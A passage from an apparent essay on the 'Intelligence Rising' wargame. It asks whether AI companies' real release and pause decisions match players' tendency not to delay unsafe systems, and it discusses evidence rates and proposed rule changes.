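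However, Anthropic seems to have reasoned much like players in Intelligence Rising, to whom waiting seemed pointless when a rival was close. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. But Anthropic changed a promise, and a company can still decide to wait without having promised to. The pledge also concerned development, which some of the game's teams did pause.

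Two decisions by two companies would be weak evidence even if both supported the same conclusion. Suppose AI companies finish 20 major models in a year, tests raise serious concerns about five of them, and the companies delay one. They have shown restraint in one of five relevant cases, not one of 20. People outside the companies usually hear about the delay but not about the concerns with the other four models, so they can't calculate that rate.

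The games also leave the rate of delay uncertain. Even if all 17 forms that the facilitators filled in recorded no delay, similar players could still delay in as many as one game in six, at the usual 95% confidence level. Delays that rare would still be worrying, but a single delay in the real world wouldn't refute the pattern.

The organisers could learn more by making the game's choice resemble OpenAI's. They could give each company a product already on sale and change the rules so that a company that delays a release loses a quarter's revenue rather than the whole game. If teams then began to hold back unsafe systems, the original pattern of releasing them would apply mainly to a final race for AGI. If they still released everything, OpenAI's decision in September would be harder to explain, and the organisers would have good reason to ask AI company employees what the players were missing.
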